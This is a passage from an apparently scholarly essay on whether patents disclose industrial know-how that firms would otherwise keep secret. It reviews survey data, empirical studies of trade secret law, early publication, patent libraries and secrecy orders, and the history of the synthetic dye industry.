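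In *Patents and the Diffusion of Technical Information*, Bessen (2005) compared diffusion with and without a patent system and showed that patents need not increase it. Knowledge can spread without patents because some inventors license their secrets and others fail to keep them. Suppose the dye works would have licensed its secret process to five factories under promises of confidence. If it instead patents the process and licenses nobody, anyone can read the recipe, but five fewer factories learn how to run it well. Bessen's result does not show that patents usually reduce diffusion. Their effect has to be measured, because theory alone cannot settle it.

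### What firms say about secrecy and patents

The best-known early survey came from Yale. In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of manufacturing business to rate how well different methods protected the returns from innovation, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

Managers gave secrecy an average rating of 4.3 for new processes, compared with 3.5 for patents. For new products, they rated patents at 4.3 and secrecy at 3.6. Levin and colleagues suggest this is because firms can hide a process fairly easily but want customers to see and buy a product. Managers rated lead time, the advantage of being first, above both, at 5.1 for processes and 5.4 for products.

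The averages hide large differences between industries. Product patents scored 6.5 in drugs and 6.1 in organic chemicals, but only 3.4 in computers. This is probably because a firm can fairly easily show that a rival's molecule is identical to its own, whereas two parts of a complicated machine may do similar work in different ways. In the model, this corresponds to a higher θ for molecules.

Some managers also gave reasons for patenting that had little to do with preventing copying. Firms used patents to measure the performance of their research staff, or to enter countries that required them to license technology to a local company. Such patents could disclose know-how even where the simple model predicts secrecy.

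In the 1994 Carnegie Mellon survey, reported in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) asked 1,478 US manufacturing research laboratories what share of their innovations each method had protected effectively. Secrecy had protected about half of both product and process innovations, while patents had protected about 35% of product innovations and 23% of process innovations. Even drug companies rated secrecy the most effective method, and about twice as effective as patents for their processes.

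Both surveys mostly missed young companies. *High Technology Entrepreneurs and the Patent System* (Graham, Merges and colleagues, 2009) reported a 2008 Berkeley survey of 1,332 US technology startups. Biotechnology startups ranked patents as the most important way to gain a competitive advantage from their technology. Software startups ranked them last of seven methods, behind secrecy, copyright and being first to market.

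The survey also asked why each company had not patented its last major unpatented innovation. Companies could give several reasons.

| Reason for not patenting | Biotechnology | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Did not want to disclose information | 59% | 25% |
| Thought trade secrecy was adequate | 49% | 29% |
| Cost of getting a patent | 43% | 64% |
| Cost of enforcing a patent | 36% | 52% |
| Competitors could easily invent around it | 42% | 46% |
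| Did not believe it was patentable | 28% | 42% |

In their answers, biotechnology companies valued patents most and were also the most worried about what patents reveal. The two answers can be consistent, because a company can patent a molecule and keep the method of producing it secret. The companies' reluctance to disclose also suggests that they expected competitors to learn something useful from a patent. This is mild evidence against the view that patents disclose nothing, although it comes from inventions the companies did not patent.

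For software companies, disclosure was a minor concern compared with cost. Startups that had obtained a patent reported paying an average of more than $38,000 for the most recent one, which is a lot for a product that may be obsolete in a few years. Many software companies also thought they could not get a patent. A company that has already ruled out a patent has little reason to worry about what it would reveal, so the low figure for disclosure does not show that software companies were happy to share their methods.

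Graham and colleagues found a similar contrast between products and processes. Startups that focused on new products ranked patents second, after being first to market, while those that focused on new processes ranked them last. The difference between biotechnology and software remained among companies that focused on products, so it did not arise simply because software companies develop more processes.

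In government surveys covering a wider range of firms, more firms also rate secrecy as important than patents. Hall and colleagues report that 45% of innovating UK firms between 1998 and 2006 rated secrecy as of medium or high importance, compared with 26% for patents. Among US firms that did research in 2008, 67% considered trade secrets at least somewhat important, and 41% said the same of patents on inventions.

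These percentages don't measure the share of know-how that firms hide. A company may value trade secrecy because it protects customer lists and prices, which can't be patented. Another may have one crucial patent and a hundred trivial secrets. But the surveys make it hard to believe the *Kewanee* majority's view that inventors would rarely pass up a patent they expected to get.

### What happened when states strengthened trade secret law

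If secrecy and patents are alternatives, stronger protection for secrets should reduce patenting, especially of inventions that firms can hide. An invention is visible if a product on sale reveals it, as with a new kind of hinge, and hidden if it does not, as with the dye works' process. *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation* (Ganglmair and Reimers, 2019) used the spread of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act to test this prediction.

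They used an index, built by the economist Ivan Png, that scores each state's protection of trade secrets from 0 to 1. Adopting the act raised the score by 0.42 on average. Virginia, for example, stopped requiring owners to show that they used or intended to use a secret, and allowed higher punitive damages. But protection became weaker in Arkansas and Pennsylvania and stayed the same in three other states.

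Ganglmair and Reimers examined about 1.45 million patents filed from 1976 to 2008, each with all its US inventors and owners in one state. They used the wording of the claims to separate process patents from product patents, as a rough way of distinguishing hidden from visible inventions. They compared patenting in the same technology across states and years, which helps to separate the effect of the law from that of a national boom in a field such as semiconductors.

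After a typical strengthening of the law, process patents fell by about 5.0% and product patents by about 0.6%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Another statistical method gave larger falls for both, but process patents still fell more than three times as much. When the researchers pretended that each state had adopted the act one to four years earlier than it did, the effect on the share of process patents disappeared. This makes it less likely that the states already had different trends in that share before adoption.

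The response was stronger among individuals and small firms than among large firms. It was also stronger in fields such as chemicals and drugs, where firms tend to protect an invention with either a patent or secrecy. In fields such as electronics and machine tools, where firms often combine the two, the share of process patents hardly changed.

This is some of the most direct evidence for the first premise, that patents bring out industrial know-how that would otherwise stay secret. If modestly stronger protection for secrets led firms to withhold some processes, then under the weaker law patents had been revealing processes that firms could have hidden. It also counts against Lemley's hope that weak trade secret protection would keep firms from switching. Still, the fall was only 5%, so the great majority of process patents continued as before. And because nobody can count the inventions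 that firms keep secret, the result depends on the assumption that firms kept developing patentable processes at about the same rate.

Technology can still progress when inventors patent less. Ganglmair and Reimers note that Png found higher research spending where trade secret protection became stronger. Some of the resulting inventions will eventually leak and help others. Ganglmair and Reimers simulated the balance between encouraging research and sharing its results. A little protection raised the total benefit to society, while a lot reduced it by cutting later inventors off from earlier inventions. The best level of protection was higher where research was expensive. The researchers had to choose values for the costs and the visibility of the inventions, so their results illustrate the trade-off but do not settle it.

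In a 2024 revision of their paper, they also cite Wang (2023), who found that other firms benefited less from a company's research (smaller technology spillovers) where trade secret protection was stronger. This counts somewhat against Lemley's claim about sharing, although a measure of benefits to other firms generally could miss additional sharing with a few chosen contractors.

Some courts have gone further and restricted where people may work. Under the inevitable disclosure doctrine, a court can keep a former employee from working for a competitor because the new job would inevitably involve the old employer's secrets. The employee need not have taken any documents or threatened to reveal anything. In 1998 a Utah court applied the doctrine to former employees of the software company Novell who had started a business in the same field. Other states reject it. Under the 2016 federal act,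 a judge cannot forbid someone to take a job, and can place conditions on the job only if there is evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely because of what the person knows.

*Trade Secrets and Innovation* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, 2018) found that innovation fell as a result of states adopting the doctrine, which gives employers more protection. The evidence comes from patents, so part of the decline may be inventions that firms made but kept secret. But the doctrine can also keep know-how that no patent would have disclosed, such as the foreman's skill at judging froth, from reaching a rival's staff.

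## Whether people learn from patents

When a firm patents a process instead of keeping it secret, the public gains knowledge only if somebody reads the patent and uses the information in it. Roin and other legal scholars doubt that this happens often.

Their doubt is hard to test because a patent reveals an invention and restricts its use at the same time. Suppose the dye works patents its metal-salt process and rivals patent six related processes over the next ten years. The rivals may have learned about metal salts from the specification. But they may have looked for alternatives only because the claims barred them from using the original, or they may already have been working towards metal salts. If no related processes appear, perhaps nobody read the patent, or perhaps rivals learned a lot from it but found that the claims covered anything they could develop from it.

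De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2020), in *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?*, describe an ideal experiment that would compare how many later inventions built on the same invention in two worlds, one where the inventor applies for a patent and one where the inventor keeps it secret. Nobody can run this experiment, so economists have looked for occasions when a government changed who could read patents, or how soon. In the United States, a 1999 law made applications public earlier, new libraries brought patents closer to readers, and secrecy orders hid some inventions.

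### What a patent citation records

Most of these studies count patent citations. A US patent lists earlier documents that are relevant to whether its invention is new, and economists commonly treat a citation as a sign that the later invention built on the earlier one.

However, a citation does not show that the later inventor had read the earlier patent. Examiners add citations when they search the prior art. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, writes that examiners appear to have supplied most citations until 1992, when the USPTO began requiring applicants to disclose related prior art. Gross therefore treats citations as a measure of how close two inventions are, not of whether information passed between them.

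Figures in Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), *Patent Publication and Innovation*, suggest that this distinction matters. Just before the 1999 law took effect, the first application to cite a US patent came an average of 30 to 33 months after the patent's own filing date. But the patent office published nothing until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. Many of the citing inventors therefore probably applied before they could read the patent they cited, at least in its US version.

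Citations also miss a good deal of learning. A rival that reads the dye patent might drop a project that would have duplicated it, or use it to develop a better process and keep that process secret, and neither would produce a citation.

### Publishing applications sooner

The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 introduced publication of most US patent applications after 18 months. This changed when the public could read them but left the patent owner's exclusive right much as it was. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had signed a letter to the Senate opposing early publication because they thought it would harm inventors and stifle new inventions.

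Hegde and colleagues studied 316,563 US patents, filed between 1998 and 2003, whose owners had also applied to the European Patent Office for the same invention. The European office had published applications at 18 months since it opened in 1977, so the law changed when the US document appeared but not when its European twin did. Growing interest in a technology should increase citations to both twins. Any extra rise for the US twin would point to earlier US publication as the cause.

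After the law, US patents gained 14.7% more citations than their twins over the ten years following publication. The US patents in the sample averaged about 14 citations in that time, so the gain was roughly two per patent. Over five years the gain was 5.7%, and over three years US patents' citations fell relative to their twins'. The drop probably comes from the researchers' choice to start each count when the document became public. For most older patents that was the day of the grant, when a patent usually attracts extra attention.

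The first citation also came about 25% sooner. Part of this speedup is automatic, because here the researchers counted from the filing date and the law made applications visible earlier. In the journal version, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023) estimate that the law brought publication forward by about a year and a half on average. Cutting 25% from a lag of 30 to 33 months saves about eight months, so the first citation moved forward by much less than publication did.

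The European office was already publishing the same inventions at 18 months, so an American engineer could have found the technical details there. But Hegde and colleagues argue that inventors mostly search at home, which would make their estimate conservative. They found a larger effect when they used Japanese twins, which are harder for Americans to read, and the smallest effect for international applications that WIPO publishes in one place and passes on to national offices. Both results fit their explanation, but they would also fit if American lawyers and examiners, rather than inventors, search mainly American documents.

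Companies did not cite their own earlier patents significantly more after the law, which counts somewhat against that alternative. An examiner with more documents to search might be expected to find more of a company's own patents too, whereas publication should not teach a company anything about its own inventions.

Earlier publication can also save researchers from repeating each other's work. Hegde and colleagues measured how far each patent overlapped with later ones in the same technical subclass. After the law took effect, the most similar patents became less alike, as one would expect if inventors had seen rivals' applications and steered away from them. More distant patents became more alike, which suggests that inventors were borrowing from work they would previously have missed. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications.

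Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020) tested the effect on duplication more directly in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* by counting how often an earlier application blocked a later one. They found that the law reduced such duplication in both the US and European patent systems. As Hegde and colleagues put it in an article for CEPR, a European network of economists, examiners rejected fewer applications for overlapping with previous patents. This is good evidence that applicants, or at least their lawyers, read what the patent office published, but weaker evidence that firms saved money on research. If a chemist sees the dye works' application after spending two years on metal salts, the firm can avoid the filing fee but has already paid for the research.

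Hegde and colleagues also looked at research spending by publicly traded companies. The law brought publication forward most for companies in fields with slow patent examination. A company's research spending rose by about 4% for every 16 months or so by which publication came earlier. This does not fit the Nobel laureates' fear that early publication would discourage research. But it is weaker evidence than the comparison of twins, because fields with slow examination may have differed from others in ways that also affected spending.

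In *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion*, Baruffaldi and Simeth (2020) looked for a jump in citations to patents filed after the exact date the law took effect. Citations increased, but the citing patents were no more widely spread geographically than before and came from a slightly narrower range of technologies. Baruffaldi and Simeth conclude that earlier publication helps inventors within the subjects they already follow and can understand.

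This is compatible with the greater overlap that Hegde and colleagues found between distant patents, because they compared only patents in the same subclass. A dye chemist might learn sooner about an unfamiliar kind of dye, but would be no more likely to come across a useful patent on ceramics.

Baruffaldi and Simeth also found an especially strong increase in citations from patents filed by specialist patent attorney firms. Some of the extra citations may therefore have arisen because lawyers had more documents to search, rather than because engineers had more to learn from. De Rassenfosse and colleagues describe the study as evidence that inventors do not use the technical information in patents at all, which is a stronger conclusion than Baruffaldi and Simeth's own.

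### Bringing patents to local libraries

Before the internet, anyone who wanted to search complete US patents had to visit the patent office's headquarters or a patent library. Only 20 of these libraries existed in 1975. The patent office then set out to have at least one in every state and reached that goal in 1997. The new patent libraries were existing libraries that applied to join, made room for 20 years of patents and trained staff to help people search them.

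A patent applies across the whole country, so opening a patent library lets local people read patents there without changing their legal right to use the inventions. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, compared the areas within 15 miles of 45 new patent libraries with the areas around 267 other libraries, mostly in the same states, that held government documents but not patents. They followed each area from five years before the opening to five years after.

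Before the openings, patenting in the two groups of areas followed similar trends. Afterwards, inventors near the new patent libraries obtained about 3.2 more patents a year per 100,000 residents than expected from the trend in the comparison areas, an increase of 18%. With other comparison groups, the estimated increase ranged from 8% to 20%. It was about 13% when the researchers compared libraries only with others that later joined the program. These estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the 18% figure runs from about 1% to 35%.

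Some librarians may have applied to join because they expected a local boom in invention, in which case the boom would be wrongly attributed to the library. Furman and colleagues cannot rule this out, but it seems unlikely to be the main cause, because Honolulu and Big Rapids, Michigan, got patent libraries before San Francisco did. Some librarians also told the researchers that the annual training trip to Washington had attracted them.

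Other results suggest that people really were learning from the patents:

- The increase was strongest in chemistry, where a patent is harder to write vaguely because it often has to give a formula.
- It came mainly from patents containing words that were new to the area but had already appeared in patents elsewhere.
- It was much weaker between 15 and 50 miles from the library, and disappeared beyond that. The typical user travelled 11 to 20 miles.

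Visitors could also have learned how the patent system works and then patented inventions they would otherwise have used without a patent. Library staff were not allowed to give legal advice, and the number of local patent attorneys did not change, so this is probably not the whole explanation. The additional patents attracted about as many citations each as earlier ones, which suggests they were not trivial.

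The Cato Institute, a US think tank, published a summary of the 2018 draft that gives a slightly lower estimate of 17%. The summary also reports that the effect was strongest in the 1980s, after the libraries introduced computer databases, and that libraries opened after patents became searchable online had no effect. This is what one would expect if visitors had come for the information, because someone who can read a patent at home does not need a library 15 miles away. The lack of an effect in the internet era therefore does not mean that people had stopped learning from patents.

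The libraries' patent services were cheap, costing an average of about $57,000 a year per library, including salaries, in a survey from 1991 and 1992. Furman and colleagues provide good evidence that reading patents helps inventors, at least in chemistry. But every patent on the shelves would have existed without the libraries, so the study provides no evidence on whether the patents' owners would have kept their inventions secret if they couldn't patent them.

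### Inventions that the government kept secret

Secrecy orders allow the opposite comparison, because they hide inventions that their owners had tried to patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the USPTO can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm national security. The office then neither grants nor publishes the patent. An inventor who describes the invention to anyone who does not already know about it can go to prison for up to two years. An order lasts one year, but the government can renew it indefinitely.

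De Rassenfosse and colleagues studied secrecy orders on patent applications filed between 1982 and 2000, all of which the government later lifted. They could not count citations to a patent while it was secret, so they counted citations to the older patents it cited. Suppose a 1980 patent on a radar antenna leads to an improved antenna in 1985, and the government keeps the improvement secret. If other engineers would have learned from the improved antenna, fewer of them will work on that kind of antenna, and the 1980 patent will receive fewer citations.

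The researchers compared 505 older patents whose successors had been secret for more than three years with 1,244 similar patents whose successors had not. Matched patents had received equal numbers of citations before the order. While the orders lasted, the first group received about 41% fewer citations than the second. Other statistical methods gave reductions of between about 30% and 50%.

| Later patents counted | Citations while the order lasted, relative to the comparison group |
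|---|---|
| All | 41% fewer |
| In the same technical class as the secret invention | 62% fewer |
| From owners within 500 km | No clear difference |
| From owners 500 to 1,000 km away | 68% fewer |
| From owners more than 1,000 km away | 33% fewer |
| From US government agencies | Slightly more |
| All, where the order lasted less than a year | No clear difference |

The last two rows are checks. Government agencies could still read the secret applications, and they did not lose interest in the subject. Orders of less than a year should have had little effect, because the patent office typically took about 23 months to grant and publish a patent anyway.

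The researchers also repeated the analysis by counting later patents with similar wording instead of citations. They describe the result as similar in size, but their figures imply a fall of only about 14% to 23%, depending on the method. The direction is the same, but the loss of later inventions may be closer to a fifth than to two fifths.

It is also unclear how much of the loss comes from hiding the patent itself. Once inventors have applied for a patent, they can discuss their work at trade shows or publish it in journals with less fear that somebody will take it. Legal scholars call this peripheral disclosure, and a secrecy order prevents it too. De Rassenfosse and colleagues think the patent document matters because the effect appears only among distant inventors, who are less likely to pick up knowledge informally. But those inventors would also have relied more on journals and trade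 shows. The study is therefore stronger evidence that secrecy slows later invention than that engineers read patents.

Gross studied a much larger program, the secrecy orders that the USPTO issued during the Second World War on more than 11,000 applications, about one in every 25. On 30 November 1945 it lifted almost all the orders still in force, so an invention from 1940 could have stayed secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. This let Gross compare inventions kept secret for longer and shorter periods, after allowing for differences between ordinary patents filed in the same years and fields.

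Among firms without wartime government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. For government contractors, the length of secrecy made no detectable difference. Contractors could ask for permission to share secret inventions, particularly with military suppliers, so the secrecy orders may have isolated them less.

The USPTO began printing citations on patents only in 1947, so any wartime citations are missing. Gross therefore also traced new technical words from the titles of wartime patents and found a similar pattern. Words from inventions kept secret longer appeared in fewer later patents.

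The damage seems to have been temporary. Patents filed three or four years after a secret invention were less likely to cite it if it had been secret for a long time, but the difference faded among patents filed later. Gross calls this a lost generation of inventions. Other inventors apparently returned to the subject once they could read about it. This partly supports the *Kewanee* majority's view that secrecy mainly delays progress, although these secrets came out through government release rather than discovery by somebody else.

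Besides stopping people from reading the patents, the wartime orders suspended the patent rights and could keep products off the market. Gross searched the catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. Some later inventors may have been held back because they could not buy and examine a product, a problem that reading the patent specification would not have solved.

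### What researchers say about reading patents

Surveys avoid the problem of interpreting citations by asking researchers directly. Ouellette's survey of 211 nanotechnology researchers, which she summarized for IPWatchdog, found that 64% had read patents. Among those who read them for scientific information rather than legal reasons, 60% found something useful. One respondent trusted patents more than journal articles, saying that academics deliberately left out steps others would need to reproduce their work.

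But only 38% of the readers thought that the patents they had read were reproducible. Ouellette and some former colleagues also examined nanotechnology patents. They found useful information that was missing from the scientific literature, but many of the patents lacked details they thought necessary to make the invention. A patent can evidently be worth reading without being a complete recipe. A chemist can learn from it that metal salts are worth trying, even if the chemist then has to find the right temperature.

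Earlier surveys can seem contradictory, partly because they asked different questions. In a 1994 survey of manufacturers that Ouellette cites, about 50% of US respondents said patents had been a moderately or very important source of information for a recent project, compared with 62% for scientific publications. In Japan, patents were by far the most important source. De Rassenfosse and colleagues cite a survey from 2000 in which about 400 US inventors named one or two significant influences on an invention they had patented. Only 5% mentioned the patent literature. An engineer could easily have found a patent useful without naming it as one of the top two influences.

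The answers also depend on the field, with researchers in biotechnology and chemistry turning to patents for technical information more than other researchers do. The effect in the library study was also strongest in chemistry. Results from chemists are therefore a poor guide to how much a programmer would learn from patents.

Some engineers may avoid reading patents for legal reasons. A US court can triple the damages against a company that knowingly infringes a patent, and is more likely to do so if there is evidence that the company's engineers had seen the patent. Some attorneys therefore advise their clients not to read patents at all. If most engineers followed this advice, publishing patents would do little to spread technical knowledge, however clear the specifications were.

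Few researchers seem to follow this advice. Only three of Ouellette's 211 respondents could be described as avoiding patents because of this risk, and other survey evidence also suggests that it deters few people. The share may be higher in industry as a whole, because much nanotechnology research was still basic science, and a university scientist has less reason to worry about such a lawsuit than an engineer designing a product for sale. People who avoid patents on a lawyer's advice may also be reluctant to say so in a survey.

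### When rivals read each other's applications

Firms can use what they learn from a rival's published patent application to compete with that rival or to cooperate with it. Boot and Vladimirov (2025), in *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy*, argue that when firms patent improvements to established technologies, they can cooperate on them more easily and so earn more. The firms then have less reason to invest in disruptive technologies that might replace the established ones.

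Boot and Vladimirov tested this theory using a patent reform that made information about applications widely accessible. Afterwards, firms cooperated more and their prices rose relative to their costs. The share of patents on nondisruptive inventions also increased substantially. Cooperation could benefit the public if, for example, two dye firms license each other's processes and both make better dye. But customers may pay more if the firms also compete less on price.

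Hegde and colleagues found signs of the same shift towards smaller improvements. After the 1999 law, inventors patented ideas that drew on a narrower range of earlier technologies, and owners renewed fewer of their patents, which suggests that they valued them less. A small improvement to a known process has obvious predecessors to cite, so the increase in citations could partly reflect this shift, even if inventors were not learning much more.

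Boot and Vladimirov also found that some firms patented more after the reform, while others patented less and relied more on secrecy. In their theory, a firm may choose secrecy to strengthen its commitment to a disruptive technology. If so, earlier publication could reveal ordinary improvements sooner but lead firms to keep some of the more radical inventions secret.

It is difficult to say how many inventions were kept secret instead, because none of these studies covers inventions that their owners never tried to patent. Hegde and colleagues report that US patenting rose by about 6% after the 1999 law, so firms that chose secrecy did not reduce the total. Only 8.6% of successful applicants between 2000 and 2003 opted out of early publication, but these applicants had already decided that a patent was worth the disclosure. A dye works that kept its recipe secret because of the new law would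 appear in neither figure. If firms tend to hide their largest improvements, as Anton and Yao's model predicts, even a few such firms could be withholding a good deal of technical knowledge.

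## How industrial chemistry moved from secrecy to patents

Early synthetic dye firms relied heavily on secrecy until the 1870s and then turned to patents, which lets researchers see some of the industry's unpatented inventions. People who argue that patents lead firms to disclose secret know-how usually have this industry in mind.

### Dye makers lose their secrets

In March 1856 William Henry Perkin, a teenager working in a home laboratory in London, turned aniline, a chemical made from coal tar, into a purple dye later known as mauve. Perkin was an assistant to August Wilhelm Hofmann, the German head of the Royal College of Chemistry, as Travis recounts in *150th Anniversary of Mauve and Coal-Tar Dyes*. By 1859 mauve and a second dye, aniline red, were commercial successes, although no chemist could say exactly what they were.

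In the early 1860s, Hofmann studied aniline red with help from manufacturers. Pure aniline would not produce the dye. According to Travis's *Color By Design Before 1890*, the London dye maker Edward Nicholson told Hofmann he had long known this. Hofmann then examined the impure aniline that factories used, found that it also contained a related substance, toluidine, and reported that the dye needs both aniline and toluidine. Other dye makers could then learn from a scientific paper what at least one manufacturer already partly knew.

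Many manufacturers still thought secrecy was the best protection, especially in Germany, where the states had different patent systems and examiners understood little about new chemical processes. But secrets did not always last. In 1859, the Lyon firm Guinon, Marnas et Bonnet adopted a secret method of making a dye from phenol. According to Chastrette (2009), the method stayed secret until 1862 and the firm then patented it, while the chemists Kolbe and Schmidt found the same dye by their own route.

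Chemists also became better at working out what a dye was from a sample. In 1875 Hofmann published the chemical structure of eosin, a successful new dye. In 1877 he did the same for chrysoidine, which three chemists had been keeping secret. One of them, its discoverer Otto Witt, was furious. Hofmann replied that "the time of the 'Arcanists' is over", meaning the keepers of secret recipes, and that anyone who set colleagues a chemical puzzle should expect them to solve it.

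Two years later Witt described the consequences of Hofmann's paper in a talk reported in the *Chemical news and Journal of physical science*. Almost every manufacturer of aniline dyes had started research on chrysoidine's chemical family, and the number of patents was constantly increasing. But dye makers had not given up secrecy, and Witt's connection with his employer had kept him from describing all his own new dyes in full.

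### What the German law of 1877 protected

Germany's first national patent law came into force in 1877 and required applicants to describe an invention well enough for other experts to use it. Firms could patent a process for making a chemical but not the chemical itself, so a firm that found a different way to make a rival's dye could sell the same dye. Dye makers had lobbied for this rule, according to ICIS's *Germany beat the British to dominate dyes* (2008), which quotes the business historian Johann Peter Murmann.

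A German dye maker could patent only the production routes it described, not the molecule itself. This gave firms a reason to hire chemists to look for alternative routes, and later to patent as many routes as they could before rivals found them. It also meant that a firm had to disclose its production method to get protection, and rivals could not necessarily have worked out that method from the dye.

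Rival firms read the descriptions in each other's patent applications. Homburg (1992), in *The emergence of research laboratories in the dyestuffs industry, 1870–1900*, finds that several of the larger German dye firms set up research organisations between 1877 and 1883. University-trained chemists had worked in the industry long before, but mostly as managers, works chemists and analysts. Homburg quotes the memoirs of a chemist at BASF's main laboratory, who had hoped to get ideas by learning in the factories what the business needed. The firm told him to study competitors' patent applications instead. He may have read them as much to find gaps in the claims as to learn chemistry, but either way they influenced his research.

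Secrecy continued inside the factories. In 1863 and 1864, the dye firm Kalle barred one of its chemists by contract from the production rooms. In the early 1880s, when patents were available throughout Germany, another firm, Oehler, still required its laboratory chemists to sign very strict contracts.

Cramer writes in *Patent Law, Research, and Competitiveness* that historians usually credit the German dye industry's rise to patent law and a supply of well-trained chemists. But Meinel (2001) notes in *Sceller l'alliance* that German firms were already meeting almost half of world demand for dyes in 1877, so the new patent law cannot explain how they reached that position. It is also hard to tell how much of the later patenting was due to the law, because it took effect just as Hofmann was showing that chemists could uncover a dye maker's secrets.

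### Exhibits at the world's fairs

Evidence from Britain and the United States helps with this problem, because neither country adopted the German law. *Innovation without Patents* (Moser 2012) covers more than 8,000 British and American innovations shown at world's fairs between 1851 and 1915. In 1851, 89% of the British exhibits were unpatented.

The biggest differences were between industries. Moser's summary of this research, *Determinants of Creativity and Innovation*, reports that American and British inventors used and avoided patents in the same industries, although the two countries' laws were very different. Exhibits from countries with no patent laws were concentrated in a few fields, including chemicals, scientific instruments and food processing. Products in those fields were hard to reverse engineer, so inventors could protect them by secrecy.

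Moser argues that scientific breakthroughs, including the publication of the periodic table in 1869, made secrecy less effective for chemicals. She compared the change in chemical patenting with changes in other industries over the same years and found a significant shift toward patenting in chemicals. Cheaper or stronger patents would have affected the other industries too, so they are a less likely explanation.

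The periodic table was probably little help to someone copying a dye made mostly of carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen. August Kekulé's 1865 theory that the six carbon atoms in benzene form a ring was more useful, because it let chemists work out how the atoms in a dye were arranged. The table is better treated as a marker of a period when chemical analysis improved in several ways.

On this evidence, chemists turned to patents when secrecy stopped working. In the simple model of choosing between the two, better chemical analysis raises the loss rate λ until a patent becomes the better option. This is a problem for the first premise, because if firms patented chemicals because rivals could now identify them, many of those patents revealed what rivals would soon have known anyway.

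The shift to patents may still have spread knowledge more widely. Moser (2011), in *Do Patents Weaken the Localization of Innovations?*, used American exhibits from four fairs to study where inventors worked. After chemical patenting increased, chemical invention became less geographically concentrated. Changes in where chemicals were produced, or in where invention took place across the economy, do not explain this.

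Patents may have helped chemical invention spread because a chemist in a distant town could now read one instead of having to work near people who knew the secret. But the chemist could also have bought a sample and analysed it. The advances in chemical analysis that pushed firms towards patents would have helped invention spread even if nobody had read a patent, so comparing chemicals with other industries cannot separate the effect of patents from that of better analysis.

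### American firms and the seized German patents

The First World War tested how much a manufacturer could do with chemical patents alone. German firms received 70% of all US patents on synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. In October 1917 Congress allowed American firms to use enemy-owned patents if this helped the war effort, and a week before the armistice it authorised the government to confiscate them. From 1919 the Chemical Foundation, acting for the government, licensed the patents to American firms. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, count more than 4,500 confiscated chemical patents, 727 of which were licensed.

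Many licensees struggled. The Winthrop Chemical Company had acquired Bayer's American machinery as well as its patents, but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody else knew how to run the machines. Du Pont's first batches of indigo came out green, and it succeeded only after long experimentation, even though it had information from a British firm that had bought a confiscated German plant. In a 1923 court case, Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, could not make the gout drug cinchophen from the German patents.

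Some of the missing information could easily have been written down. In its patents on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, BASF described the apparatus, temperatures and pressures in detail but avoided saying which catalysts to use or how to prepare them. American firms took nearly a decade to replicate the process. Winthrop had a different problem, because its staff could not have learned to run unfamiliar machines even from an honest and detailed patent.

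To measure the effect on invention, Moser and Voena divided organic chemistry into 7,248 narrow technical subclasses, 336 of which contained at least one licensed patent. After the war, American inventors obtained about 20% more patents in those 336 subclasses than the trend in the other subclasses would predict. French inventors, who could not use the licences, showed no such increase, so the American increase was probably not just a result of these fields becoming more promising. The size of the effect is less certain, because when they counted each patent only in its main subclass, the increase was 8% and they could not distinguish it from zero, although each additional licence still had a clear effect.

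The increase was also slow. It became statistically clear in 1927 and reached its full size in the early 1930s. Allowing for the time between application and grant, American invention rose sharply about six to nine years after most of the licences were issued. This delay had other causes besides missing know-how. In the recession of 1920, for example, Du Pont cut its dye research payroll from 565 people to 217 within months.

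American chemists could read these patents before the war, but the licences let firms use the inventions and learn by making them. An additional licence held by Du Pont was associated with roughly four times as many extra Du Pont patents as a licence held by another firm. If reading had been enough, who held the licence should have mattered much less. Moser and Voena warn that Du Pont may have chosen licences in fields where it was already doing research. But the long delay also suggests that firms learned mainly through practice.

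Patents seem to have spread know-how much better among established German firms than to newcomers. BASF's chemists got ideas from their competitors' patent applications, but they already had years of experience with similar reactions. A patent only has to be clear enough for skilled readers to follow, and in 1919 the United States had few people skilled in synthetic dyes.

The seizure does not appear to have driven German firms back to secrecy in the United States, perhaps because they regarded it as a wartime exception. German inventors' US patents in these classes of chemistry recovered from 32 in 1919 to 353 in 1930, more than before the war. Baten, Bianchi and Moser also found that the licensing was associated with a 28% increase in invention in Germany. These figures come from patents, however, so they do not show how much the firms left out of their patents.

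### Why a formula is hard to write vaguely

An inventor can describe part of a machine as a "fastening means" and leave the reader unsure what it looks like. It is harder to be this vague about a chemical. Adding one oxygen atom to water (H₂O) gives hydrogen peroxide, a bleach. Ethanol and dimethyl ether have the same formula, C₂H₆O, but behave quite differently, so chemists use a structural formula, which also shows how the atoms are connected. Another chemist can make the substance and check its properties against the patent.

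A formula can also help readers find related substances. In 1863 Hofmann showed what happens when aniline red turns into aniline blue:

C₂₀H₁₉N₃·HCl + 3 C₆H₇N → C₂₀H₁₆(C₆H₅)₃N₃·HCl + 3 NH₃

The first substance is a salt of aniline red and the second is aniline. When they react, three phenyl groups (C₆H₅) replace three of the red dye's hydrogen atoms, releasing ammonia. An obvious next experiment is to replace the hydrogen with something else. Hofmann tried ethyl groups, got a violet dye, patented it and licensed it to British, German and French manufacturers. Precise descriptions like this may help explain why new patent libraries increased local invention most in chemistry.

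A dye's formula does not include the catalyst, the heating schedule or the skill needed to make it. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, the dye industry began in the early twentieth century to claim whole classes of dyes with a single generic formula. A formula with three positions, each of which can hold any of ten groups, covers 1,000 dyes. A reader can tell from it which dyes the firm claims, but not which are worth making.

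### How much would have stayed secret

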